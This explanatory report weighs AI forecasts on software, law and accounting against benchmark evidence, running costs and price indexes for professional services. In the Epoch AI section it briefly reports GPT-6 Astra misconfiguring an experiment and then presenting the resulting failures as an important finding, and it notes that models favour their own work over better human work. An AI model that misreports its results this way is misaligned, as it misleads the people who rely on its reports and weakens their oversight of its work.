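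None of these results shows that AI can do the whole job. The cup's questions resolve within four months, while many institutions need forecasts years ahead, and good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over such periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that someone has to choose the questions. In Good Judgment's trials, AI wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous resolution rules or missed the political context. A company deciding whether to build a factory may gain more from a better question than from a slightly better probability. No contest records whether clients made better decisions.

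AI has already changed forecasting services for clear questions with short deadlines. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Software

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. His deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

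The 90% forecast was about right for some programmers at the forecaster's own company, Anthropic. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as saying that he deleted his code editor after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 because he realized he hadn't needed it for weeks. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. But most programmers work elsewhere, on older systems and with less enthusiasm for AI, so this doesn't show that the forecast came true for software in general.

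The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, then adopts an agent that adds 9,000 more. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the programmers still write as much as before and have ten times as much new code to maintain. On another team, AI might write every line while the engineers spend the whole week deciding what to build and diagnosing failures.

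In June 2026, Anthropic advised users of Claude Fable 5 to pick a job they would expect to take a week, let the model interview them about what they wanted, and come back the next morning. The model works better when they also give it a way to check its results. Cherny trusted it with more complex work than earlier models because it confirmed that it had fixed a fault before reporting success. Engineers who use AI this way write little or no code, but they still choose the work, specify it and decide whether to accept it.

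People can now hand very large software jobs to AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. On FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of difficult programming work, the model scored 69.9%, up from 56.3% for the previous version.

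An operating system is a huge project but unusually well specified, because textbooks explain what it has to do and it is obvious when a computer fails to start. A company's billing software may be much smaller but harder for AI if half of its rules were never written down and the person who knew them has retired. Amodei's forecast expected the change too soon for programmers in general and was roughly on time for those who build AI, but it was only about who writes the code.

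### Law and accounting

Mustafa Suleyman's forecast for law and accounting is bolder than Amodei's for software. In a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, he predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office professionals within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between February and August 2027. He named no test, so a fair check is whether AI can finish realistic assignments well enough that a firm would accept them without rework.

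Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe one of the hardest tests, which they built with 14 specialist firms. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and software engineering. When it launched on 2 November 2026, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored 0% in law and in finance, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. In one finance task, which is much like a junior associate's work on a real deal, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files.

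GDPx understates how well AI can do ordinary legal and accounting work. Kan and colleagues chose fields where the most expensive models would be worth paying for, so the tasks are harder than a routine tax return or a standard lease. By 26 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken first place in the ranking, although Kan and colleagues judged it poor at software engineering.

OpenAI reports better progress on other tests of professional work. On Harvey LAB-AA, a model receives a detailed brief, finds the facts in several documents and produces a piece of legal work that has to meet every requirement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. This ratio is hard to interpret without the pass rates, because 10% against 5% would mean something very different for a law firm than 80%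 against 40%.

For accounting, the closest test is AA-AnalystAgent, in which models answer questions using figures from real spreadsheets and reports. One question asks for California's Medicaid spending on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A question with even one wrong answer counted as a failure. This strict standard seems reasonable, since an accountant who asks only once can't tell whether the answer is one of the wrong ones.

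Harvey LAB-AA gives a score of zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Court cases show why such errors matter. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected hundreds of court decisions about AI-invented material. These cases show that a lawyer's signature on a document doesn't guarantee that the lawyer checked it. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right, and many of the cases involve older models.

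Suleyman's forecast has two to eight months left, and it looks likely to fail if "fully automated" means that no professional needs to review the work. It could look much better if he meant that AI writes the first draft of most documents, but his wording suggests the stricter meaning.

### Why a model can win half the time and still fail every task

AI looks better on *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work. It covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and software developers. The tasks would take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's and say which they prefer. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in September 2025, the experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2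 had reached about 71% on the same measure.

The results measure which work graders preferred, not whether it was acceptable, so a score above 50% doesn't show that AI has overtaken the professionals. If an AI's report is clear and attractive but has a wrong total, a grader who misses the error may well choose it over an accountant's correct but ugly one. *GDPval* explicitly counts style and format among the things experts consider. Under30CEO reports that human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Each task also gave the model all the details it needed, while a real accountant spends much of the week getting them from clients.

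In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked each result against a list of things they would expect from an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these expectations on average. A manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

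An AI that scores 65% on a task may save less than 65% of the time the task takes, because the remaining points may be the difficult ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that they couldn't produce an answer in 22% of the runs. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Correcting the setting takes a minute, but to notice that the finding is false, someone has to understand the experiment about as well as if they had run it themselves.

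Professional work often has to be right in every part, so a model that meets most criteria can still produce work that usually needs correction. The data company Surge AI tested models on 100 tasks with documents from fields such as law, finance and health care. GPT-5.5 met about 77% of the criteria on average but got only 25% of the tasks completely right. If a model had an independent 77% chance of meeting each criterion, it would get a task with just five criteria completely right about 27% of the time.

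Scores on real work are still rising, though unevenly. In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious obstacle to having AI check AI.

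These weaknesses are hard to reconcile with a forecast now coming due, Anthropic's expectation, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, that systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That no longer seems far-fetched in mathematics, where AI can now solve important open problems. Yet leading models still couldn't meet the standard for an Epoch AI employee on more ordinary tasks. Unlike the correctness of a proof, the quality of a chart depends on what its readers need to know and what the designer leaves out. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* makes a similar observation about Claude Fable 5.2, which it calls "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. The remaining gaps are harder to describe than before because they are no longer mainly simple errors.

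The way Epoch AI chose its tasks also makes AI look slightly worse than it is. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the group keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, AI could keep failing its tests even as staff hand over more of the job. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, tried to automate his own work in February 2026. AI failed every task he gave it, and he predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

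## Has AI become cheaper to run as fast as predicted?

Explaining an MRI report to a patient now costs about three cents with OpenAI's strongest public model and a few hundredths of a cent with one of its small models. Each figure is a published price multiplied by an amount of text, so a forecast of running costs can be wrong about the amount of text even if it gets the price right.

### How AI companies charge

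Developers who build on an AI model pay by the token, a small chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. Companies quote one price per million tokens for input, which the model reads, and a higher one for output, which it writes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output. The small GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*. Suppose the MRI report and the patient's question come to 1,500 tokens and the explanation to 500. With Astra the cost is

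(1,500 × $8 + 500 × $40) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.032

and with Luna it is $0.0004.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that text as output. If Astra reasoned for 20,000 tokens first, the same explanation would cost 83 cents. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that running the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the company's set of benchmarks cost between $1.42 and $6.24 per task, depending on the effort level the user chose, even though the price per token stayed the same.

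Most individuals don't pay these prices directly. They use a free version or pay a flat monthly fee with usage limits, so they benefit from cheaper models through higher limits or a better free chatbot.

Researchers track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as a particular benchmark score. A lower price per token isn't a saving if the cheaper model does the task worse, for example by misreading a medical scan.

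### The tenfold rule

The best-known rule of thumb about running cost comes from *Three Observations*, which OpenAI's chief executive published on 9 February 2025. Altman (2025) wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months". He presented this as an observation and discussed what would follow if it continued, but he gave no end date and named no benchmark. Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given the same figure in November 2024.

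Altman's own example doesn't match his rule or OpenAI's published prices. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, or more than 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens, so a 150-fold drop would have brought the price to 20 cents, but OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5. The much smaller GPT-4o mini, at 15 cents, comes closer.

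Stanford's AI Index offered better evidence two months later. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, that of the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a 280-fold drop in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* (2025) gave the period as 18 months, which would make it 43-fold a year.

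Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 Altman was saying it looked as if "we're about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'". The phrase comes from a 1954 forecast about electricity, which utilities still meter. OpenAI also still meters the use of its models. Nobody can score this version of the forecast because it doesn't specify a price.

### Epoch AI's estimate and the 750-fold example

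The most thorough test of the tenfold rule came in September 2026. Epoch AI calculated the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill at each point since 2023, counting the tokens each model used. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost fell by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost is left after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

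Altman's rule was therefore close, and if anything a little low. Over two years it predicts a 100-fold fall in cost, compared with 169-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

In Roodman and Bye's main example, the cost fell much faster than their average of 13-fold a year. The example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents per question, and just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, though Roodman and Bye write 725-fold, presumably from unrounded figures. At their average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold (13^1.5) in 18 months.

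Two details need correcting. The 75% is a score adjusted for guessing, so it means 81.25% of answers were right, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains. Roodman and Bye also date o3 to 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's own table of models gives 16 April. With the later date, the drop would have taken about 15 months, and the average rate would produce only a 25-fold drop in that time.

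This is partly because o3's score was new and expensive. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. If the decline slowed steadily between those two rates, the cost would fall about 135-fold in the first 18 months.

OpenAI also cut the price of o3 itself by 80% in June 2025, to $8 per million output tokens, after Google had priced a similar model far lower, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*. If Epoch AI's figure of 30 cents reflects the launch price of $40, an answer from o3 would have cost 6 cents within two months of its release. GPT-5.6 Luna's output price in July 2026 was $6, about a seventh of o3's launch price, so most of the 750-fold drop must have come from shorter answers and later discounts.

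### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's rates of cost decline were lowest on game puzzles, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and highest on mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. Small models may have caught up faster in mathematics because its answers are easy to check during training.

The rate of decline depends even more on the starting score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimated that the cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. But on GPQA Diamond it fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A low score was already cheap to reach in 2024, so there was little left to save. At first, only one large model may reach a top score, and its owner can charge a premium. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition then removes the premium, though they did not test this. An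 earlier Epoch AI analysis of token prices found an even wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a far smaller fall in the price per token, about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate is smaller because Zhu measured how list prices changed across the whole market for models of equal capability, while Epoch AI's method follows a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears. Existing models barely got cheaper, and almost all of the fall came from new models that did more for a similar price.

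| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's rule | "A given level of AI" | 10-fold |
| Stanford's AI Index | Price per token at GPT-3.5's level | about 19-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Zhu, equal capability | List price per token across the market | 1.7-fold |
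| Zhu, existing models | Each model's own list price | 1.07-fold |

Altman's forecast was about the cost of "a given level of AI", which is what Epoch AI measured, so it is fair to judge the forecast against Epoch AI's figures. Zhu's last figure is closer to what a hospital would have seen if it had signed a contract in early 2025 and kept the same model. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 3.8-fold a year when they counted every model, compared with 5.3-fold when they counted only the models with the best score for the money.

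The choice of period can also mislead, because prices drop in steps when new models arrive. In Zhu's data, two months in 2025 account for half of the total fall, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026. Someone who checked the tenfold rule over only those six months could have concluded that it no longer held.

All of these estimates except Altman's depend on benchmarks, and some models may do well because their developers trained them for the test. To check how much this could matter, Zhu dropped six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in price became much slower under two of three statistical methods. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. That isn't strong evidence against Epoch AI's findings, because the data included only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch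 AI had found cheapest for their level.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall into three parts by comparing all models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Many companies host the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the computing costs. If prices fell faster for all models than for open-weight ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly figures multiply as follows:

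1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (cheaper chips) × 3.2 (better models and software) ≈ 5.3

On a mathematics contest, competition contributed a factor of 2.5, and the other two parts were almost the same. The split is rough because the 90% interval for the 5.3 figure runs from 2.4 to 11.5.

The largest part covers several techniques. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, so they need less memory. A "mixture of experts" model uses only part of its network for each token. Better training data also helps. When OpenAI halved the prices of its two cheaper models in autumn 2026, it credited more efficient serving, including better reuse of text a model has already processed.

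Chips improve more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 of 2016, or roughly 1.5-fold more each year. Competition can remove a profit margin only once, so anyone who forecasts that the 13-fold rate will continue for another decade has to assume that better models and software will make up the difference.

### Why a bill can rise anyway

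A customer's bill is the number of tasks times the tokens per task times the price per token, so it can rise even when the same work becomes cheaper. For example, a clinic might use AI to explain 1,000 scan reports a month, at 500 output tokens per report and $20 per million tokens. Ignoring input tokens, it would pay $10 a month. A year later, a small model at $0.50 per million could do the same work for 25 cents, a 40-fold drop. But if the clinic instead chose a top model at $40 per million, let it use 5,000 tokens per report for reasoning and explanation, and expanded the service to 3,000 reports a month, it would pay $600, or 60 times its original bill.

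The best models stay expensive because each new one replaces the last at the top of the price list. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8, so the price fell less than fourfold in more than three and a half years. Sometimes the top price rises. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at two and a half times the per-token price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

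Newer models also tend to use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending, though much less of the progress in mathematics and software did. By contrast, an analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the length of task AI can complete doubled about every three months even after excluding runs that cost more than a set fraction of a person's pay for the same work. But AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make it look more economical than it is.

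With OpenAI's November 2026 models, buyers could get the performance of two months earlier for much less money. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, one-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price in September. On OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra at about one-seventh of the cost, so it probably also used fewer tokens. Buyers who wanted the newest top model also did better than the long-run trend would suggest. On a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

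By almost any estimate, token use has grown faster than prices have fallen. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that token use rose more than 25-fold in a year. Even if the price per token had fallen 13-fold in that time, total spending would have nearly doubled. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the running cost of a process built on AI agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028, because an agent queries the model many times to finish one job. This could happen even if Altman's forecast also comes true.

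### Are companies selling below cost?

If investors are subsidizing AI use, some of the fall in price does not reflect lower costs. A reader made this point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article and expected the curve to be much flatter once AI companies' losses were included.

Selling below cost probably has only a modest effect on how fast costs appear to have fallen. If prices covered the full cost in 2023 but cover only half of it now, a price fall of 13-fold a year, or about 2,200-fold over three years, would mean that costs fell about 1,100-fold. That is still more than 10-fold a year. Prices of open-weight models have also dropped quickly, and the companies that host them have less reason to sell at a loss because customers can easily take the same model elsewhere.

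Anthropic's finances also make a large general subsidy unlikely. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and took in $16.8 billion in revenue, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. These totals leave out salaries and other expenses, and they don't show whether each product covers its own costs.

Flat subscriptions are the most likely exception, because heavy users pay the same as light ones. Tom's Hardware reports that a shift to per-token pricing earlier in 2026 pushed customers over budget. Some had probably been using far more computing than their old fees covered.

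## Has expert advice become cheaper to buy?

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American doctors' fees have risen more slowly than other prices, while lawyers' fees have risen much faster. Tax preparers' fees have roughly kept pace with other prices over the past year. There is no official price series for tutoring. The cost of running AI has fallen 13-fold a year, and there has been no comparable drop in any of these fees, although some freelancers and at least one large homework-help company have lost income.

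### What professionals charge

A price index sets the price in some base period to 100 and follows it from there. To see whether a service has become cheaper relative to everything else, divide the change in its index by the change in the index for all consumer prices. In October 2026 the index for physicians' services stood at 441.260 and the general index at 337.511, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026). In November 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published 415.048 and 297.711. So the calculation for doctors is

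(441.260 ÷ 415.048) ÷ (337.511 ÷ 297.711) = 1.063 ÷ 1.134 = 0.938

Doctors' fees rose 6.3% while prices in general rose 13.4%, so doctors' fees fell 6.2% relative to general prices. The table gives the same calculation for the other services. A lapse in government funding stopped the bureau from collecting prices in October 2025, so the latest full-year comparisons run from September to September.

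| Service | Period | Change | General inflation | Change relative to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Nov 2022 to Oct 2026 | +6.3% | +13.4% | −6.2% |
| Doctors | Sep 2025 to Sep 2026 | +2.1% | +3.7% | −1.5% |
| Hospitals | Nov 2022 to Oct 2026 | +23.4% | +13.4% | +8.8% |
| Lawyers, consumer prices | 2022 to 2025, yearly averages | +19.8% | about +10% | about +9% |
| Lawyers, producer prices | Sep 2025 to Sep 2026 | +7.3% | +3.7% | +3.5% |
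| Tax preparation, producer prices | Nov 2025 to Oct 2026 | +3.6% | about +4% | close to zero |
| Tutoring | no series | | | |

AI probably had little to do with the fall in doctors' fees relative to prices in general, because the fall began before ChatGPT's launch. In the twelve months before the launch, doctors' fees rose 1.5% while prices in general rose 7.1%. That is a relative fall of 5.2%, nearly as much as in the four years since.

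The longer record comes from producer prices, which track what sellers receive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) shows that the price of physician care rose 22.6% from March 2009 to October 2026. Legal services rose 104% over the same period, and tax preparation rose about 42% from April 2009. By comparison, consumer prices rose about 59% between March 2009 and October 2026. Physician and legal prices were diverging long before chatbots could give advice, so a forecaster who credits AI with making physician care relatively cheaper would also have to explain the trend in those earlier years.

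Doctors' fees have fallen by about 1.6% a year relative to other prices since November 2022. At that rate, they would be about 15% lower in relative terms in January 2035 than in February 2025. That is well short of the 25% fall that would confirm the strict version of Gates's forecast, and most of the 15% fall might have happened anyway.

Doctors' pay is a poor substitute for these figures because a doctor can earn more at the same fees by seeing more patients or reading more scans. Radiologists' pay has risen far faster than the fee index.

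Consumers paid 19.8% more for legal services in 2025 than in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026). The yearly increase slowed from 8.3% in 2023 to 4.3% in 2024, then rose to 6.0% in 2025, while law firms were buying AI tools in large numbers. Thomson Reuters, which collects billing data from American law firms, reported that the hourly rates clients agreed to pay rose about 6.5% in 2024.

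Producer prices for legal services rose 7.3% in the year to September 2026. This figure joins a broad index to its main component, which has the same name. As a check, the rise is also 7.3% from the September 2025 legal services figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index* (2026) to the September 2026 law-office figure in its *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026). The rise from October to October was 6.3%, so the exact figure depends on the month.

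The same bureau breaks legal prices down by type of work. These are the changes from March 2025 to March 2026, based on preliminary figures:

- civil negligence, +9.5%
- business and commercial law, +8.4%
- real estate, +8.3%
- labor and employment, +8.2%
- wills, estate planning and probate, +3.6%

The price of wills rose least, but one slow year is very weak evidence of competition from AI, even though a simple will is one of the easiest legal documents for a chatbot to draft. The wills index didn't move at all from February to December 2025, which may mean that it follows a small number of lawyers who change their prices once a year.

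The legal figures are also sparsest where free advice would matter most. The bureau's tables have no figures for family law or criminal law, and the October 2026 consumer price index has no entry for legal services. Someone facing eviction or a custody dispute is much more likely to try a chatbot than a company buying a competitor is, but the published figures mostly cover what companies pay.

The price record for accounting is short and noisy. Tax preparation prices rose 3.6% between November 2025 and October 2026, but only 0.4% if the comparison starts in December, because the index jumped 3% that month. The broader index for accounting services fell 1.5% from January to May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but certified public accountants' prices had risen 2.8% in the four months to February. Accounting is a very seasonal business and the bureau doesn't seasonally adjust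 these series, so the fall may be partly seasonal.

Consumer price data are too imprecise to show whether expert advice has become cheaper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) reports that tax preparation and accounting fees fell 0.9% in October, with a standard error of 2.09 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 3%. Older pay surveys by the same bureau found that median pay rose 2.3% for accountants and 3.7% for lawyers in the year to May 2024, while prices rose 3.3%. Neither figure suggests that AI had made these professionals noticeably cheaper to employ.

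No good price series exists for tutoring, and no official figure shows whether families pay human tutors more or less than they did in 2022. The nearest category in the consumer price index is "fees for lessons or instructions", which rose 0.6% in October 2026. The bureau groups it under recreation, with club memberships and tickets to sporting events, so it can't be used as a measure of tutoring prices. Khanmigo is cheap for schools, but it is an AI tutor, so its price doesn't show what families pay human tutors.

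### Where income did fall

The clearest losses are among online freelance writers. Their clients can switch to a chatbot the same day because no license requirement, insurer or long contract prevents it.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, before and after ChatGPT's launch. They compared people in writing-related work with people in work that ChatGPT did less well. A general slump on the site would have affected both groups, so a difference between them is better evidence of AI's effect than a before-and-after comparison alone. The writers' monthly jobs fell by about 2% relative to the others and their monthly earnings by about 5%, which implies that they earned roughly 3% less per job. Having a strong record did not protect freelancers from these declines.

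Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied demand on another large freelance platform. Within about eight months of ChatGPT's launch, new job posts for writing, coding and similar work had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that was harder to automate. The remaining posts tended to be for more complex work and to offer slightly higher pay. Someone who tracked only posted pay would have concluded that freelance work was getting more expensive and missed that many clients had stopped paying for it.

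Both designs assume that the two kinds of work would have followed similar paths without AI. They may not have, because demand for online work boomed during the pandemic and may have faded faster for one kind than the other. Writers who moved into the comparison jobs could also have pushed down earnings there, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it was. The results describe the first months of ChatGPT, and the models of late 2026 can do far more of this work, so the early estimates may be a poor guide to freelancers' incomes today.

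AI has been competing with people for longer in translation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American labor markets with different levels of Google Translate adoption, and estimated that the United States had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs by 2023 than it would have had without machine translation. The estimate covers jobs that might otherwise have been created and doesn't measure the price of a translated page. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 43% of translators said generative AI had reduced their income, although members who had lost work had more reason to reply.

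In official US figures, by contrast, median pay for interpreters and translators rose about 4% in the year to May 2024. But this figure includes interpreters, who work with live speech, and excludes the self-employed, who are the most likely to have lost work to machines.

Paid homework help collapsed most visibly. Chegg sells students subscriptions to worked solutions. In May 2023 its chief executive said ChatGPT was making it harder to sign up new customers, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. Revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024. In October 2025 Chegg cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a drop in visitors from Google. Chegg had already sued Google over the AI summaries that appear above search results, so AI probably caused part of the drop in visitors too.

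Students who left Chegg may now pay nothing, but the company's lost revenue doesn't show that its subscription became cheaper for those who stayed. The students who left may not be better off, since free answers can raise homework marks but lower exam results, as happened in the Turkish trial of GPT-4.

### How a price index can miss a fall in price

To compile the consumer price index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices from about 22,000 shops, hospitals and other businesses. It tracks the price of the same service at the same kind of seller, and weights each change by how much households spend. This works well for things people keep buying, but badly when they switch to a free substitute from somewhere else.

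Suppose a group of people had 100 questions last year and took all of them to a professional who charged $100 each. They spent $10,000. This year they take 30 of the questions to a free chatbot, and the professional raises the fee by 5%. They now spend

70 × $105 + 30 × $0 = $7,350

which is $73.50 per question. The index follows the professional's fee and shows a 5% rise. The average cost of getting a question answered has fallen by 26.5%.

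The actual change in price depends on how good the free answers are. If all 30 are as good as a professional's, people are getting the same thing as before for $73.50 per answer, and the index has the direction wrong. If the free answers are worthless, people have bought only 70 answers at $105 each, and the index is right. If each free answer is worth half a professional one, the group has the equivalent of 85 professional answers for $7,350, or $86.47 each.

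Even that overstates the savings if bad answers cause harm. The group saved $2,650 in total, and one person who stays home with an emergency because of a bad answer could face a hospital bill many times larger.

The fall can also be overstated, because free advice encourages people to ask questions they would never have paid to ask. If the same group also put 200 idle questions to the chatbot, the average cost would drop to $24.50 per question, although nobody would have saved any more money. A fair measure must include only questions that people would otherwise have taken to a professional, or count the extra ones at what the answers are worth to them.

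The spending weights can reflect some of the switch to free answers, but only slowly. Physicians' services made up 1.805% of the consumer price index in both October 2022 and August 2025, and 1.648% in September 2026. Part of that drop comes from doctors' fees lagging behind other prices. The rest reflects updated spending data, and households can spend less on doctors for many reasons. A smaller weight makes doctors' fees count for less in the index, but it doesn't record the free answers as a price cut.

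The economist William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s how large this kind of error can become. He estimated the price of light itself over two centuries, measured in lumen-hours, instead of the price of candles, lamp oil, gas or electricity. The price of 1,000 lumen-hours fell from about 40 cents in 1800 to about a tenth of a cent in 1992, unadjusted for inflation. Conventional methods, which follow the price of each fuel, would have shown the price of light rising three- to fivefold. They missed most of the fall because it came from better lamps and switches to new kinds of lighting, and each switch started a new price series.

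Nordhaus's history of light prices is a good reason not to treat a rising fee index as proof that expert advice is getting more expensive. But the analogy is imperfect because advice is harder to measure than light. A lumen-hour is the same whether it comes from a candle or a bulb, and anyone can check it with a light meter. The equivalent unit for advice would be something like a correct decision about whether to go to the hospital. In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots made that decision no better than people using their usual sources, so by this measure chatbots had not yet made advice cheaper than what was already free on the web.

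### When cheaper advice leads to a bigger bill

AI can also raise what patients and insurers spend, and a price index can miss that too. Many American doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and write the notes. Fuller notes can justify a higher charge. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays roughly $90 for a routine return visit and $130 for a more complex one. If a practice has 50 visits of each kind and better notes move 10 from the lower level to the higher, the total rises 3.6%, from $11,000 to $11,400. Neither fee has changed, so an index of fees for a given type of visit would not rise.

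Something like this seems to be happening. Riverside Health, a hospital network in Virginia, reported that after it adopted an AI scribe, the amount of billable work its doctors recorded rose 11%, and the number of serious diagnoses documented per visit rose 14%. Insurers are worried about increases like these, though the figures are Riverside's own and some of the rise may have come from other changes made in the same period.

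AI could also raise spending by leading to more follow-up care. In the aneurysm comparison at Northwell Health, the algorithm found more aneurysms than the radiologists but also raised more false alarms. If doctors acted on its alerts, spending would rise because some patients would get treatment they needed and others would get unnecessary scans and appointments.

In *AI Will Deliver Care to Billions*, a note for investors, Wright, Zercher and colleagues (2026) forecast that diagnosis will become nearly free but that medical spending will rise because people will use more care. They project that the extra spending will add up to $5.9 trillion by the late 2030s, a little more than the United States spent on health care in 2024. They expect costs to fall in the long run, as AI takes over more of the work and insurers start paying for results. They also cite an American Medical Association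 survey in which 81% of doctors used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023.

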